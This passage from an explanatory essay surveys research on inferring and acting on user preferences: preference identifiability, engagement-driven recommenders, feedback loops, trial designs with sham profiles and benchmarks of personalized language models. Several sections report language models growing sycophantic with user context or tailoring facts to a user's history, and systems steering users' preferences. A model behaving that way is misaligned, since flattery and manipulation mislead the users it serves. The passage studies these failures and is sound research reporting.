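Researchers can then judge a model that predicts people's preferences against how often people agree with themselves, rather than against 100%. The reward model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* correctly predicted 72.8% of strong preferences, while always guessing the more common answer would have been right 55% of the time. The researchers point out that the model's accuracy is close to the 73.9% rate at which people agreed with themselves.

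A model's accuracy can exceed people's self-agreement, though. If people's preferences are equally strong in every comparison and they pick the response they favor about 85% of the time, they will agree with themselves about 74% of the time, but a model that always predicts the favored response will be right about 85% of the time. If they instead have a fixed preference in 48% of comparisons and choose at random in the rest, they will also agree with themselves 74% of the time, but no model can predict their choices more accurately than that. The reward model may therefore be near the highest possible accuracy or about 12 points below it, and we can't tell which from a sample of ten people.

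Agreement between different people is a poor substitute for this measure. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), recent language models agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another. They agreed less on tasks where the annotators also agreed less. This comparison makes sense when everyone is judging the same text by the same standard. But two users can disagree about the length of every answer while each has a stable preference, and a good user model should be able to predict both.

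## Inferring what people want from what they do

Since people's answers depend on how and when someone asks, a developer might prefer to watch what they do. Most recommendation systems rely on what economists call revealed preferences, the preferences that people's choices seem to express. If a user keeps watching cooking videos, the system infers that they like cooking videos. Inverse reinforcement learning methods use behavior to infer a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how much the person values it. All these methods need an assumption about how people turn what they want into what they do, and developers can't derive that assumption from behavior alone.

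### One user, three explanations

Suppose a user watches videos until 2 a.m. every night. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function plus a planner, the process that turns rewards into actions, mistakes included. The paper shows that for any behavior and any reward function, some planner would produce that behavior from that reward function. Here are three combinations that fit this user perfectly.

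| What the user wants | How the user acts | What would serve the user |
|---|---|---|
| To watch videos until two (reward of 1 for doing so) | Always picks the action with the highest reward | More videos |
| Not to watch them (reward of −1) | Always picks the action with the lowest reward | Help with stopping |
| Nothing in particular (reward of 0 for everything) | Follows a fixed habit | It makes no difference |

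Many people sometimes give in to one more video when they want to go to sleep, and their viewing records look the same as those of someone who is enjoying the videos.

More observation doesn't solve the problem, because the proof holds even if the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. If the user stops watching at midnight when autoplay is off, autoplay may have been keeping them up against their will, or they may have liked the videos but not enough to keep choosing new ones.

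### Why the simplest explanation is no help

When several theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Any explanation must reproduce the behavior, so none can be much shorter than a bare description of it. All three in the table are close to this minimum, because each is that description plus a line or two of code. Reversing the sign of both the rewards and the planner also turns any explanation into its opposite and adds almost nothing to its length. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell even whether the user likes the videos or hates them.

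A realistic explanation would probably be longer, because it might have to specify that the user enjoys the first few videos, underestimates how tired they will be, and finds it harder to stop on Sundays. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and call it a conjecture, but the problem of reversed signs doesn't depend on it.

It does help to make a normative assumption, which is an assumption about which actions express a person's wishes and which are mistakes. A developer might assume that people are roughly rational apart from certain known biases, or that regret in the morning counts for more than a click late the night before. People constantly make such assumptions about one another and often agree on them.

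Knowing how someone reached a decision can also help an observer infer what they want. In one of the paper's examples, Alice calls a bet at poker. She may want to win money and have worked out from the cards that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter her opponent by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her reasoning would distinguish these goals, but an observer would have to know what each step in it refers to, which is hard to learn from studying a brain.

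Language models can now infer goals from actions. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) combines a language model with inverse planning, a method that works out what a sensible person would do in pursuit of each possible goal and favors the goals that best predict the observed actions. On 300 scenarios in which someone searches an apartment for an object, the combined method was more accurate overall than the other text-based methods tested, including plain GPT-4. It works because people usually act on their goals, for example by going to the fridge when they want something from it. A language model's training text also includes a great deal about people who regret staying up late, so the model may make sensible assumptions about the late-night viewer, but those assumptions come from that text rather than from anything this user did.

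### When the ambiguity is harmless

Often a system doesn't need to know exactly what someone wants. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) studies cases in which the data narrow the reward function to a set of candidates rather than a single one. The ambiguity does no harm if every candidate leads to the same decision. Suppose a user watches a comedy every evening, because they enjoy it or because it helps them fall asleep. A comedy is a good suggestion tonight in both cases. But if the system also starts making suggestions for the morning drive, the user's reason matters. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function that fits perfectly in one environment can be almost arbitrarily wrong in another where the same actions have different consequences.

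Watching a person in several environments can narrow the set of rewards that could explain their behavior. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that two sufficiently different environments can be enough to identify the rewards up to a constant. But such proofs assume that we already know how people turn rewards into choices, for instance that they usually choose the better option and make small mistakes more often than large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024) stress in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that real behavior is much more complicated. For example, most methods assume that people discount the future at a constant rate, while research on behavior suggests that they give extra weight to the present. A program that ignores this will treat an impulsive decision to watch another video as a considered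 choice.

If the ambiguity remains, a system can still act cautiously. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the option with the best worst-case result across the preferences that could explain the user's behavior. For the late-night viewer, this might be a prompt that offers to stop, which a happy viewer could dismiss with one tap and which could give a reluctant viewer two hours of sleep. The system could also ask the user. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) considers two possible worlds that produce identical records of a user but call for different actions. Any procedure that relies only on the records will fail at least half the time in one of them, however long the records are. A reliable statement from the user, or an experiment, can distinguish the two.

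### When more watching means less benefit

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model one kind of irrationality in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They compare a video platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after seeing that a guest has emptied it, although the guest was hoping the host would take it away.

The model divides a user into an impulsive side and a reflective side. After each video, there is a probability p that the impulsive side starts another before the reflective side can object. There is a separate probability q that the reflective side still wants more. Each video is worth v to the reflective side until it has had enough, and nothing after that. The time each video takes would be worth W elsewhere. If the user opens the app at all, then on average:

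videos watched = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In both formulas, the part with q covers the videos the user's reflective side wants, and the part with p covers the extra ones the user watches on impulse. The table uses v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, so the reflective side wants five videos on average.

| Pull of the next video (p) | Videos watched | Benefit to the user |
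|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

A company that raised p and tracked only viewing would see steady success until the user suddenly quit. The value of p that produces the most viewing leaves the user with no benefit. Suppose the company instead improved its videos so that the reflective side stayed interested for longer (q = 0.9 and p = 0). The user would again watch ten videos, this time with a benefit of 10, so the company couldn't tell the two cases apart by counting videos.

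Appealing to impulse is also not always bad, since gripping videos are often better videos. If v rises by 0.08 for every 0.1 increase in p, the benefit rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then starts to fall.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective side's preferences as the person's real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and someone who thinks spontaneous evenings are often the best could reject it.

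### Twitter's ranking and what users said they wanted

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) compared Twitter's ranking algorithm with users' stated preferences. The algorithm ranked tweets by how likely the user was to engage with them, for example by replying or lingering. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then saw all of these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

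The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the newest ones, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| User wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expresses | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader feels | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Hostility toward the other political side | | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of their political opponents | | −0.17 |

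Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. Users said the extra time gave them hardly any more of what they wanted, and that the political tweets were worse. The small overall gain suggests that engagement is a better guide to what people want for some kinds of content than for others. The study's participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study also compared tweets at single moments, so it doesn't measure long-term effects.

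### The case for clicks

The survey answers are not a perfect criterion either. Participants rated about 20 tweets one after another, which is not how people read Twitter, and may have formed some of their preferences on the spot. People may also answer as the person they would like to be, asking for documentaries when they might be happier with a comedy after work.

Following stated preferences can have side effects too. From the 20 or so tweets, Milli and colleagues built a timeline of the ten that each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's selection, but mostly because it left out tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the other side stayed about the same.

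Clicks require no extra effort from users and are available for almost every item, whereas few users fill in surveys. Clicks can also improve recommendations. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) describes a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues in which personalized rankings gave consumers substantially more value than a list of bestsellers, though some gained much more than others. Economists normally calculate this value from people's choices, so the result depends on the assumption that those choices reflect what people want. That assumption is reasonable when someone compares several lamps and buys one, but less so when they let the next video start at one in the morning.

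### How a profile confirms itself

Users can click only on what a system shows them. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, 2017) describes the resulting feedback loop, in which a system learns from behavior that its recommendations have influenced.

Suppose a user has no preference between cooking and football videos and watches half of those shown. On the first day, the system shows five of each, and the user happens to watch three about cooking and two about football. After that, the system shows ten videos a day, eight of them on whichever subject has more views. The expected totals after ten days are as follows.

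| | Cooking | Football |
|---|---|---|
| Shown on day 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Watched on day 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Shown on days 2 to 10 | 72 | 18 |
| Watched on days 2 to 10 | 36 | 9 |
| Watched in total | 39 | 11 |
| Share of the videos shown that the user watched | 51% | 48% |

Cooking accounts for 78% of what the user watched, so the system stores the label "cooking fan". The label would pass a test of accuracy, because from the second day on, predicting that the user's next video will be about cooking is right 80% of the time. Chaney warns that tests on such viewing records favor systems similar to the one that produced them.

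The mistake is visible in the last row only because the system kept showing some football. Suppose the user had watched one of the first five football videos and the system had then stopped showing football. The recorded rate for football would have stayed at 20% while the rate for cooking settled near 50%.

A developer can break the loop by filling a few places in the feed at random, so that the profile doesn't affect which videos appear there. If the user watches 10 of 20 random cooking videos and 10 of 20 random football videos, those choices don't support the label. Gao, Li and colleagues (2022) did this for *KuaiRand* on the Chinese video app Kuaishou. For two weeks, they replaced some recommendations with videos drawn at random from a pool of 7,583, without telling users. They published how 27,285 people responded to these videos across 1,186,059 showings.

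That is about 43 random videos per person. If about 20 were on each of two subjects, the difference between a user's viewing rates for the two subjects would have a margin of error of about 30 percentage points. Random exposure is therefore better for checking a kind of label across many users than for deciding whether one user is a cooking fan. It also measures only what people watch when they get the chance, and a reluctant late-night viewer may watch random videos too.

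### Telling a changed person from a noisy measure

A label can also be right when the system stores it and wrong a year later. Two measurements can't separate a changed person from an unreliable measure, but three can, if reliability stays the same and later changes don't depend on earlier ones:

reliability = (correlation of 1st and 2nd × correlation of 2nd and 3rd) / correlation of 1st and 3rd

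Measuring users three times can separate real change from random error, because real change accumulates over time and random error does not. Suppose users' scores for interest in cooking correlate .60 between January and April, and .60 again between April and July. If the correlation between January and July is also .60, the reliability is .60 and the users' relative positions haven't changed. If it is .45, the reliability is .80 and their relative positions have changed, with a stability of .75 over each three-month interval.

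In recent work on personalized language models, old information about users lost value at very different speeds across datasets. *WASP* (2026) tested how well samples of a user's earlier writing help a model predict their text. The newest sample worked best, and even the oldest worked better than a stranger's. The oldest sample kept about half of the newest one's advantage over the stranger's in one dataset and 7% in the other. Some of the decline may have occurred because users changed subjects rather than preferences, since the texts were reviews and abstracts.

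*PersonaMem-v3* (2026) followed 1,554 sustained interests in records of real users' activity. Users kept returning to the same category in 77% of cases, and their interest faded in 13%. Most of these interests look lasting, although recommendations may have kept some of them going.

Life events can change preferences abruptly. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. Participants named something new they planned to do and used a seven-point scale to rate six preferences it might affect, before the event and two weeks later. After 17.5% of 470 events, between two and five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points. Some of this movement is random error, and comparing it with changes in the same people's ratings of unrelated preferences would help show how much.

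The researchers then built a test with 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversations. One user likes Socratic discussion but prefers direct advice after becoming a chief executive, and doesn't mention the change. The best of 25 models chose the right response to 52.8% of the questions, and all 25 tended to choose responses that fit the outdated preference. For two of the newest models, adding one sentence that stated the change raised accuracy by 11 to 22 percentage points.

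The models' errors are partly understandable, because a real chief executive might still enjoy Socratic discussion. More than four-fifths of the events in the human survey didn't produce a change large enough for the researchers to count, so an assistant that revised its labels after every life event would usually be wrong. Such an event is a good reason to ask the user again. Tests should also include people who haven't changed. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) leaves about 10% of its simulated users unchanged, so it can catch systems that mistake noise for a new preference.

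### When the system changes the preference

A user with no particular interest in cooking may become a real cooking fan after months of cooking videos. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) simulated users whose interest in an item rises each time they click on it and falls each time they ignore it. Four of the five recommendation methods they tested soon narrowed both the recommendations and the user's strongest interests to the same five items. The fifth, which recommended items at random, did not. Adding some randomness to the other methods usually slows the narrowing, but it can also speed it up by uncovering the items whose appeal grows fastest. Because the simulation assumes that users respond this way, it doesn't show how often real people do. If a user's interests do change like this, showing them randomly chosen videos would confirm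 the system's label of "cooking fan", because they have become one.

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which preferences a system should serve when it can change them. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them and values the first at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of these values will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, because −100 + 100 + 100 is positive. Bob will then approve of what it did.

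Serving only the preferences a person starts with would protect Bob, but it can keep other people from changing for the better. A therapy chatbot following this rule might encourage a user's unhealthy ways of thinking, even if he would have come to question them on his own. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules and find that each either risks objectionable influence or is too cautious. One of the strictest lets the system act only if every version of the person would be at least as well off, by their own standards, as if the system had done nothing, which in Bob's case prevents it from doing anything.

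The mathematics doesn't show which rule to use either. If the system offered Bob exercise that he hated at first and later loved, the numbers could be the same, and many people would approve of the influence.

Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence by comparing a person's preferences with how they would have developed without the system. A company can estimate this for groups by turning off personalized recommendations for randomly chosen users and comparing the two groups' interests some months later. If the users who kept the recommendations have narrower interests, the system probably caused the difference, but they are not necessarily worse off.

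## Testing whether acting on the label helps the user

Whether personalization leaves users better or worse off depends on what they would have received without it. A system with no information about its users can still give everyone the response that works best on average. Acting on a label is worthwhile only if it does better than that, which it may not do even when the label accurately describes something real and lasting.

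### The gain from personalization

The gain from personalization is the difference between two averages:

gain = average outcome when each person gets the treatment their label selects − average outcome when everyone gets the single best treatment

Here are invented test scores for a course with two equally large groups of students and two versions of a lesson.

| | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
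| Lesson 1 for everyone | 70 | 66 | 68 |
| Lesson 2 for everyone | 60 | 68 | 64 |
| The better lesson for each group | 70 | 68 | 69 |

Each group does best with a different lesson, so these scores pass the crossover test that learning styles failed. But assigning lessons by perfect labels would raise the average by only one point, from 68 to 69. Comparing matched with mismatched students would make the gain look like six points (69 against 63).

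Real labels contain errors. If the share of correct labels in each group is a, the average score is 63 + 6a. This is higher than the 68 students average when everyone gets lesson 1 only if a is more than 5/6, or about 83%. If 80% of the labels are correct, students average 67.8, and the school would do better to ignore the labels.

The 83% figure assumes that errors are equally common in both groups, but errors in group A do more harm. A group A student who gets lesson 2 loses ten points, while a group B student who gets lesson 1 misses out on only two. A classifier that correctly labels 98% of group A but only half of group B is right 74% of the time, yet using it raises the average by 0.4 points. One that correctly labels everyone in group B but only 74% of group A is right 87% of the time, yet using it lowers the average by 0.3 points.

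The formula also leaves out the drawbacks of labelling students. A gain of 0.4 points may not justify making them fill in a questionnaire or keeping records about them.

### A trial with four groups

A developer who doesn't know these scores has to run an experiment. The most informative design randomly assigns users to one of four groups.

| Group | What users receive | What a comparison with the "own profile" group shows |
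|---|---|---|
| Generic | A response that uses no information about them | Whether personalization makes any difference |
| Own profile | A response based on their actual labels | |
| Sham profile | A response based on someone else's labels, presented in the same way | Whether it matters that the labels are right |
| Better generic | An improved response that is the same for everyone | Whether personalization does more good than improving the product |

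The sham group is there because people may try harder with something they believe was made for them, and a language model may behave differently whenever its prompt contains extra text. Either effect could make a worthless label look useful if the only comparison were with the generic group.

Comparing only with the sham group would exaggerate the gain, since wrong labels can do harm. In the lesson example, students with random labels average 66. Perfectly labeled students would average three points more than that, but only one point more than if everyone were given lesson 1.

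Developers are most likely to leave out the comparison with a better generic response, because improving the alternative makes their own feature look worse. Suppose a chatbot gives shorter answers to users labeled "prefers short answers", and those users are more satisfied. Everyone might be happier with a short answer and a button for more detail, in which case the company doesn't need the label.

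The sham labels should be about as plausible and as common as the real ones, so that users can't easily spot them. The developer should remove anything that could identify another user and leave out labels that could be dangerous if wrong, such as allergies. If the effects of personalization build up over weeks, each user should stay in one group throughout, because switching groups between messages would carry effects from one group into the other.

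### Why the trial has to be large

Personalization depends on how an effect differs between people, which is harder to measure than the average effect. Gelman (2023) shows this in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, using an experiment where half of N people get a treatment. The standard error of the average effect, a measure of how far chance is likely to move the estimate, is 2σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the outcomes. To find out whether the treatment works better for one type of person, a researcher subtracts one type's effect from the other's. This difference is calculated from four averages, each from a quarter of the sample, so its standard error is twice as large, at 4σ/√N.

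Gelman assumes that the difference between the two types is half the size of the average effect, as when a treatment adds 25 points for one type and 15 for the other. The difference is half as large as the average effect and its standard error is twice as large, so measuring it equally well takes 4² = 16 times as many people. A study with an 80% chance of detecting the average effect would have only a 10% chance of detecting the difference. Estimates that reached statistical significance would average more than three times the true difference.

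The factor of 16 depends on that assumption. It falls to 4 if the effects are 30 and 10 points, and to 1 if they are 40 and 0. *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* sorts interactions into 12 types by their shape and size before recommending sample sizes. In an example from Data Colada, a blog about research methods, 100 people are enough to detect an effect, but testing whether another factor reduces it by 70% would take 800.

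A crossover is easier to detect, but detecting it doesn't establish a useful gain. In the lesson example, lesson 1 is 10 points better for group A and 2 points worse for group B, a difference of 12 points. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 within each group, an 80% chance of a significant result requires roughly the following numbers of students.

| Question | Size of the effect | Students needed |
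|---|---|---|
| Do the groups respond differently to the two lessons? | 12 points | 90 |
| Is lesson 1 better on average? | 4 points | 200 |
| Do perfect labels beat lesson 1 for everyone? | 1 point | 3,100 |

A study of 100 students would probably find a significant interaction but would be far too small to show that acting on the labels helps.

The developer can save some effort by leaving out users whose treatment wouldn't change. Students labeled "A" get lesson 1 under either policy, so only those labeled "B" need to take part. With perfect labels, lesson 2 gives them two extra points, and a trial needs about 800 of them. If the labels are right 90% of the time, the average benefit falls to 0.8 points, and the trial needs about 4,900.

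Researchers sometimes avoid the need for such large samples by testing each group separately and concluding that the label matters if the effect is significant in one group but not the other. Data Colada lists this among the bad inferences that let small studies seem to succeed. The inference fails because the two effects could be almost the same size, with one just reaching significance and the other just missing it.

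### What the sham profile controls for

Sandra, Olson and colleagues (2023), in *Presenting a sham treatment as personalised increases the placebo effect*, tested whether people respond to the mere idea of personalization. They showed 85 healthy young adults from McGill University a machine that supposedly relieved pain. It was a defunct electrical stimulator with dials and flashing lights, and a hidden device supplied a barely perceptible current. All participants gave saliva for a fake genetic test and took a fake skin test. The experimenters told one group that they would adjust the machine to the results, and turned its dials accordingly. They told the other group that the tests checked their eligibility and that the machine worked in general.

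The participants then received painful heat on the forearm. At first the researchers secretly lowered the temperature whenever the machine was on, to make it seem effective. After a break they kept the temperature the same whether the machine was on or off. The table shows how much less pain people reported when the machine was on, using scales from 0 to 100.

| | "Personalized" machine | Ordinary machine |
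|---|---|---|
| Intensity of pain | 5.8 points lower (11%) | 1.4 points lower (3%) |
| Unpleasantness | 7.3 points lower (16%) | 1.4 points lower (3%) |

The effect is small, and there are reasons for caution. In the published reviews of Sandra and colleagues' article, one reviewer found it surprising that the ordinary machine had no placebo effect after such convincing training. Another suggested that people in the personalized group may have found the staff friendlier. The researchers had tried to limit this by giving both groups about 300 words of information, and an assistant who didn't know which group people were in ran the pain test. Nearly all the participants were students or recent graduates, most were women, and the only outcomes were their own ratings.

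It is also unclear why the personalized machine worked better, because the two groups reported similar expectations of how effective it would be. In an experiment with web messages, however, a personalized message outperformed an ordinary one only when people expected it to. This fits the finding that students learned more from material that matched a learning style the researchers had falsely assigned to them.

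The two experiments gave conflicting results on who is most susceptible. People with a strong wish to feel unique responded more to the personalized machine, whereas expecting a personalized message had a larger effect on people who wished this less. A developer therefore can't correct for the placebo effect by excluding one type of user, and needs a control group.

If users do equally well with their own profile and a sham one, and better than with a generic response, the developer could keep the benefit without real labels, but only by misleading users. To measure the effect of merely telling users that a response is personalized, the developer could add a group that gets the generic response with a note saying it is based on their profile. Unlike a sham profile, the generic response avoids the harm that wrong labels might do.

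### When the model responds to irrelevant text

Language models can also react to the presence of context, whatever it contains. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American college students use a chatbot for two weeks, sending an average of 90 messages each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, each ending with a question such as "Was I wrong?" They adapted the conflicts from posts on a Reddit forum whose readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. A response counted as sycophantic, or overly agreeable, if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

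Each model answered without context and with three kinds of context: a student's own conversations, a memory profile that summarized them, and unrelated conversations of the same length. The table gives results for three of the models, with changes in percentage points.

| Model | Sycophantic responses without context | Unrelated conversations | Own conversations | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
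| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5 | +4 | +16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9 | +12 | +45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15 | +25 | No significant change |

The unrelated conversations serve as a sham treatment. They had about the same effect on GPT 4.1 Mini's agreeableness as the student's own conversations, so there is no sign that information about the student made the model more agreeable. In *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Zewe reports Jain's suggestion that a conversation's length may sometimes matter more than its content. Llama's figures are less certain because many contexts made it produce gibberish and the researchers had to discard them.

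The memory profiles had the largest effects on Gemini, GPT 4.1 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4's agreement rate rose by 33 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalize the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that such instructions may matter more than the information about the user. A sham condition, in which the models received another student's profile with the same instruction, would have tested this, but the study didn't include one. GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models, showed no significant change with either kind of user context, so increased agreement isn't inevitable.

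### Measuring benefit instead of approval

A user who asks whether they were wrong may be pleased to hear that they weren't, even if they were. If a trial measured only satisfaction, such sycophantic answers could count as a success for personalization.

The outcome should match the reason for using the label. For a tutoring program, it might be a test that students take without help weeks later. For a chatbot that simplifies medical information, it might be whether users can explain afterwards when they should see a doctor. Satisfaction is a suitable main outcome when the whole purpose is to please the user, as with a choice of background music. The developer should choose the outcome before the trial, because if they compare enough outcomes, one will probably favor personalization by chance.

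Tests should measure factual accuracy even when the label has nothing to do with facts. *When Personalization Misleads* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) showed that personalized models sometimes answer factual questions in line with the user's history instead of the truth. *Benchmarking and Improving LLM Robustness for Personalized Generation* (Okite, Deng and colleagues) tested 14 models and counted a model as robust only if its answers were accurate and suited the user's preferences.

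Better labels don't necessarily prevent these problems. Jain and colleagues also had two models explain policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, and asked the students how closely the explanations reflected their own political views. Giving the models access to a student's conversations made no significant difference on average. But the explanations reflected the student's views more closely, by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, when the model had understood those views. A more accurate label would therefore make the result worse for someone who wants a neutral explanation.

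The effect of personalization can also depend on the model's role. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) evaluated nine models on five sets of tasks. Personalization made the models more willing to challenge users' assumptions when they gave advice. When they acted as a social peer, it made them more likely to abandon their position under pressure. The finding about advice conflicts with Jain and colleagues' results, so a developer shouldn't assume that either result applies to a different product.

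PRISK is the broadest test of side effects. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models a user profile, memories of earlier conversations, both or neither. The profiles listed ten attributes, including age, profession, health and preferences. The table shows average scores across the models, on scales where 100 is best.

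| What the score measures | Neither | Memories only | Profile only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out irrelevant personal details | 100 | 95 | 51 | 54 |
| Including options that would be useful to the user | 81 | 55 | 43 | 40 |
| Avoiding sycophancy | 87 | 67 | 31 | 25 |

The scores fell by 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 points from "neither" to "both", mostly because of the profile. The profile also lowered accuracy by up to 4.3% on questions from standard tests of mathematics, common sense and general knowledge.

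These figures don't mean that personalization makes responses half as good. A model without personal details can't mention irrelevant ones, so the first score was bound to be near 100. Wang and colleagues also wrote the memories to be related to each question but unhelpful in answering it, so personalization could often make a response worse but rarely improve it.

The result for useful options is closer to a measure of benefit. A language model decided which of about 20 possible answers to a request for advice would be useful to each fictional person, and human annotators checked a sample of its decisions. The models left out different useful options depending on the person's gender, age and health. Someone might prefer five good suggestions to ten, but this variation is harder to defend as helpful editing.

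Wang and colleagues also tested whether sycophancy depended on the particular profile. They took 1,000 requests that had produced sycophantic responses and repeated them under 20 personalization conditions. They classified 57.8% of the cases as a general tendency and only 5.5% as specific to one profile. When they reversed the preference stated in a profile, however, 94.8% of the responses switched sides. The models often agreed with the user whatever the profile contained, but the stated preference largely determined which opinion they supported.

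Asking a model to first consider whether it needed the personal information helped most with irrelevant details, where Claude Haiku 4.5's score rose from 15.6 to 91. It helped less with the other problems. GPT-5.4-mini's score for useful options rose only from 39.1 to 45.4, compared with 86.5 when it had no user information. Users may not notice such losses, since annotators' ratings of usefulness did not fall in proportion to the changes PRISK measured.

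### Comparing personalized and generic responses

PRISK used mostly artificial conversations, whereas *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) examined 550 real conversations between 50 people and ChatGPT. Human annotators judged each step of personalization: inferring attributes, choosing the relevant ones, and using them in a response.

In the first step, Llama-3.3-70B inferred attributes from the conversations. The share of these attributes that annotators considered doubtful or wrong was 22 percentage points higher than for artificial conversations. The researchers had GPT-5.4 sort the reasons for 1,225 such judgments from both kinds of conversation.

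| Problem | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralization | 53.9% | "Is learning French", from one request for a translation |
| Missing evidence | 20.3% | A detail that appears nowhere in the excerpt |
| Confusing the task with the user | 16.1% | "Has five years of marketing experience", from a fictional cover letter |
| Other | 9.7% | A description of the current task instead of the person |

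As a safeguard, Zhang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on the annotators' judgments and used it to check each attribute. It caught 93% of the problematic attributes, although about four in ten of those it flagged were acceptable. When the researchers sent flagged attributes back to the original model for revision, the share that annotators accepted rose from 58% to more than 90% in a test on 250 attributes. To be accepted, an attribute only had to seem plausible given the conversation; the user did not have to confirm it. A revision can also be accepted because it claims less. For example, changing "is learning French" to "has asked for a French translation" makes the attribute safer but gives the system less to act on.

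The second step was to decide which attributes should influence the answer to a new request. Three annotators and five language models judged 3,969 pairs of attributes and requests. Each annotator considered about 20% of the attributes relevant, while the models chose 40% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most selective model, but only 37% of the attributes it chose were also considered relevant by most annotators. *Who Is Personalization Actually For?*, the researchers' summary from Language Interaction Lab, gives the example of a chatbot that suggests a computer-themed vacation because the user once mentioned being a software developer.

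The models' judgments matched one another more closely than the annotators' did, so comparing several models wouldn't reveal the problem. Training on the annotators' judgments helped again. Before training, a small model, Qwen3-4B, treated "is creative" as relevant to an explanation of modes and scales in music. Afterward, its answer was that the facts should stay the same. The share of its choices that annotators agreed with rose from 27% to 61%, but the share of relevant attributes it found fell from 94% to 67%.

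In the last step, the researchers gave five models only the attributes that most annotators had considered relevant. Annotators then compared each personalized response with a generic one on a five-point scale, where 3 meant no preference. They rated 54.6% of the personalized responses no better than the generic ones. The average rating was 3.18, so personalization helped slightly overall. It slightly improved the responses of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but made those of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 worse.

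This was a favorable test, because people had already removed the irrelevant attributes. The annotators also saw an attribute and judged which response they would prefer given it, which probably drew their attention to the personalization. But they were paid strangers, and they agreed only modestly. The users themselves might have valued some responses more, or found them intrusive. The ratings measure preference rather than benefit, so they can't show whether anyone made a better decision or learned more.

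Personalization could still help if a system could predict when to use it, since annotators preferred 45.4% of the personalized responses. Making that prediction seems difficult at present. Zhang and colleagues trained several models to predict the annotators' ratings, and the correlations reached only about .3.

Language models were also unreliable judges. The five that rated the same responses gave averages from 3.41 to 4.02, all above the human average, and their ratings correlated only .11 to .38 with the annotators'. Several gave higher ratings to responses that explicitly mentioned an attribute, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", though such mentions barely affected the annotators' ratings. A developer who used such a judge in a trial would probably overestimate the gain, and might then train a chatbot to mention users' hobbies more often.

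### Adapting lessons to what students already know

Prior knowledge, unlike learning styles, passes tests of whether adapting teaching to the label helps students. Beginners usually learn more from detailed guidance, such as a worked example that shows each step for solving an equation. Students who already know the steps can learn more by solving problems themselves. Researchers call this the expertise reversal effect. The Chartered College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* stresses that "expertise" here means knowledge of a narrow task, so a student can be an expert in adding fractions and a beginner in dividing them.

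The usual explanation is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Guidance saves a beginner from searching for the next step. A more advanced student has to read explanations they don't need and reconcile them with their own way of solving the problem, which leaves less attention for learning. Kalyuga (2007), in *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction*, traces this research to the mid-1990s and connects it to a search, begun in the 1960s, for teaching methods that suit students with different aptitudes.

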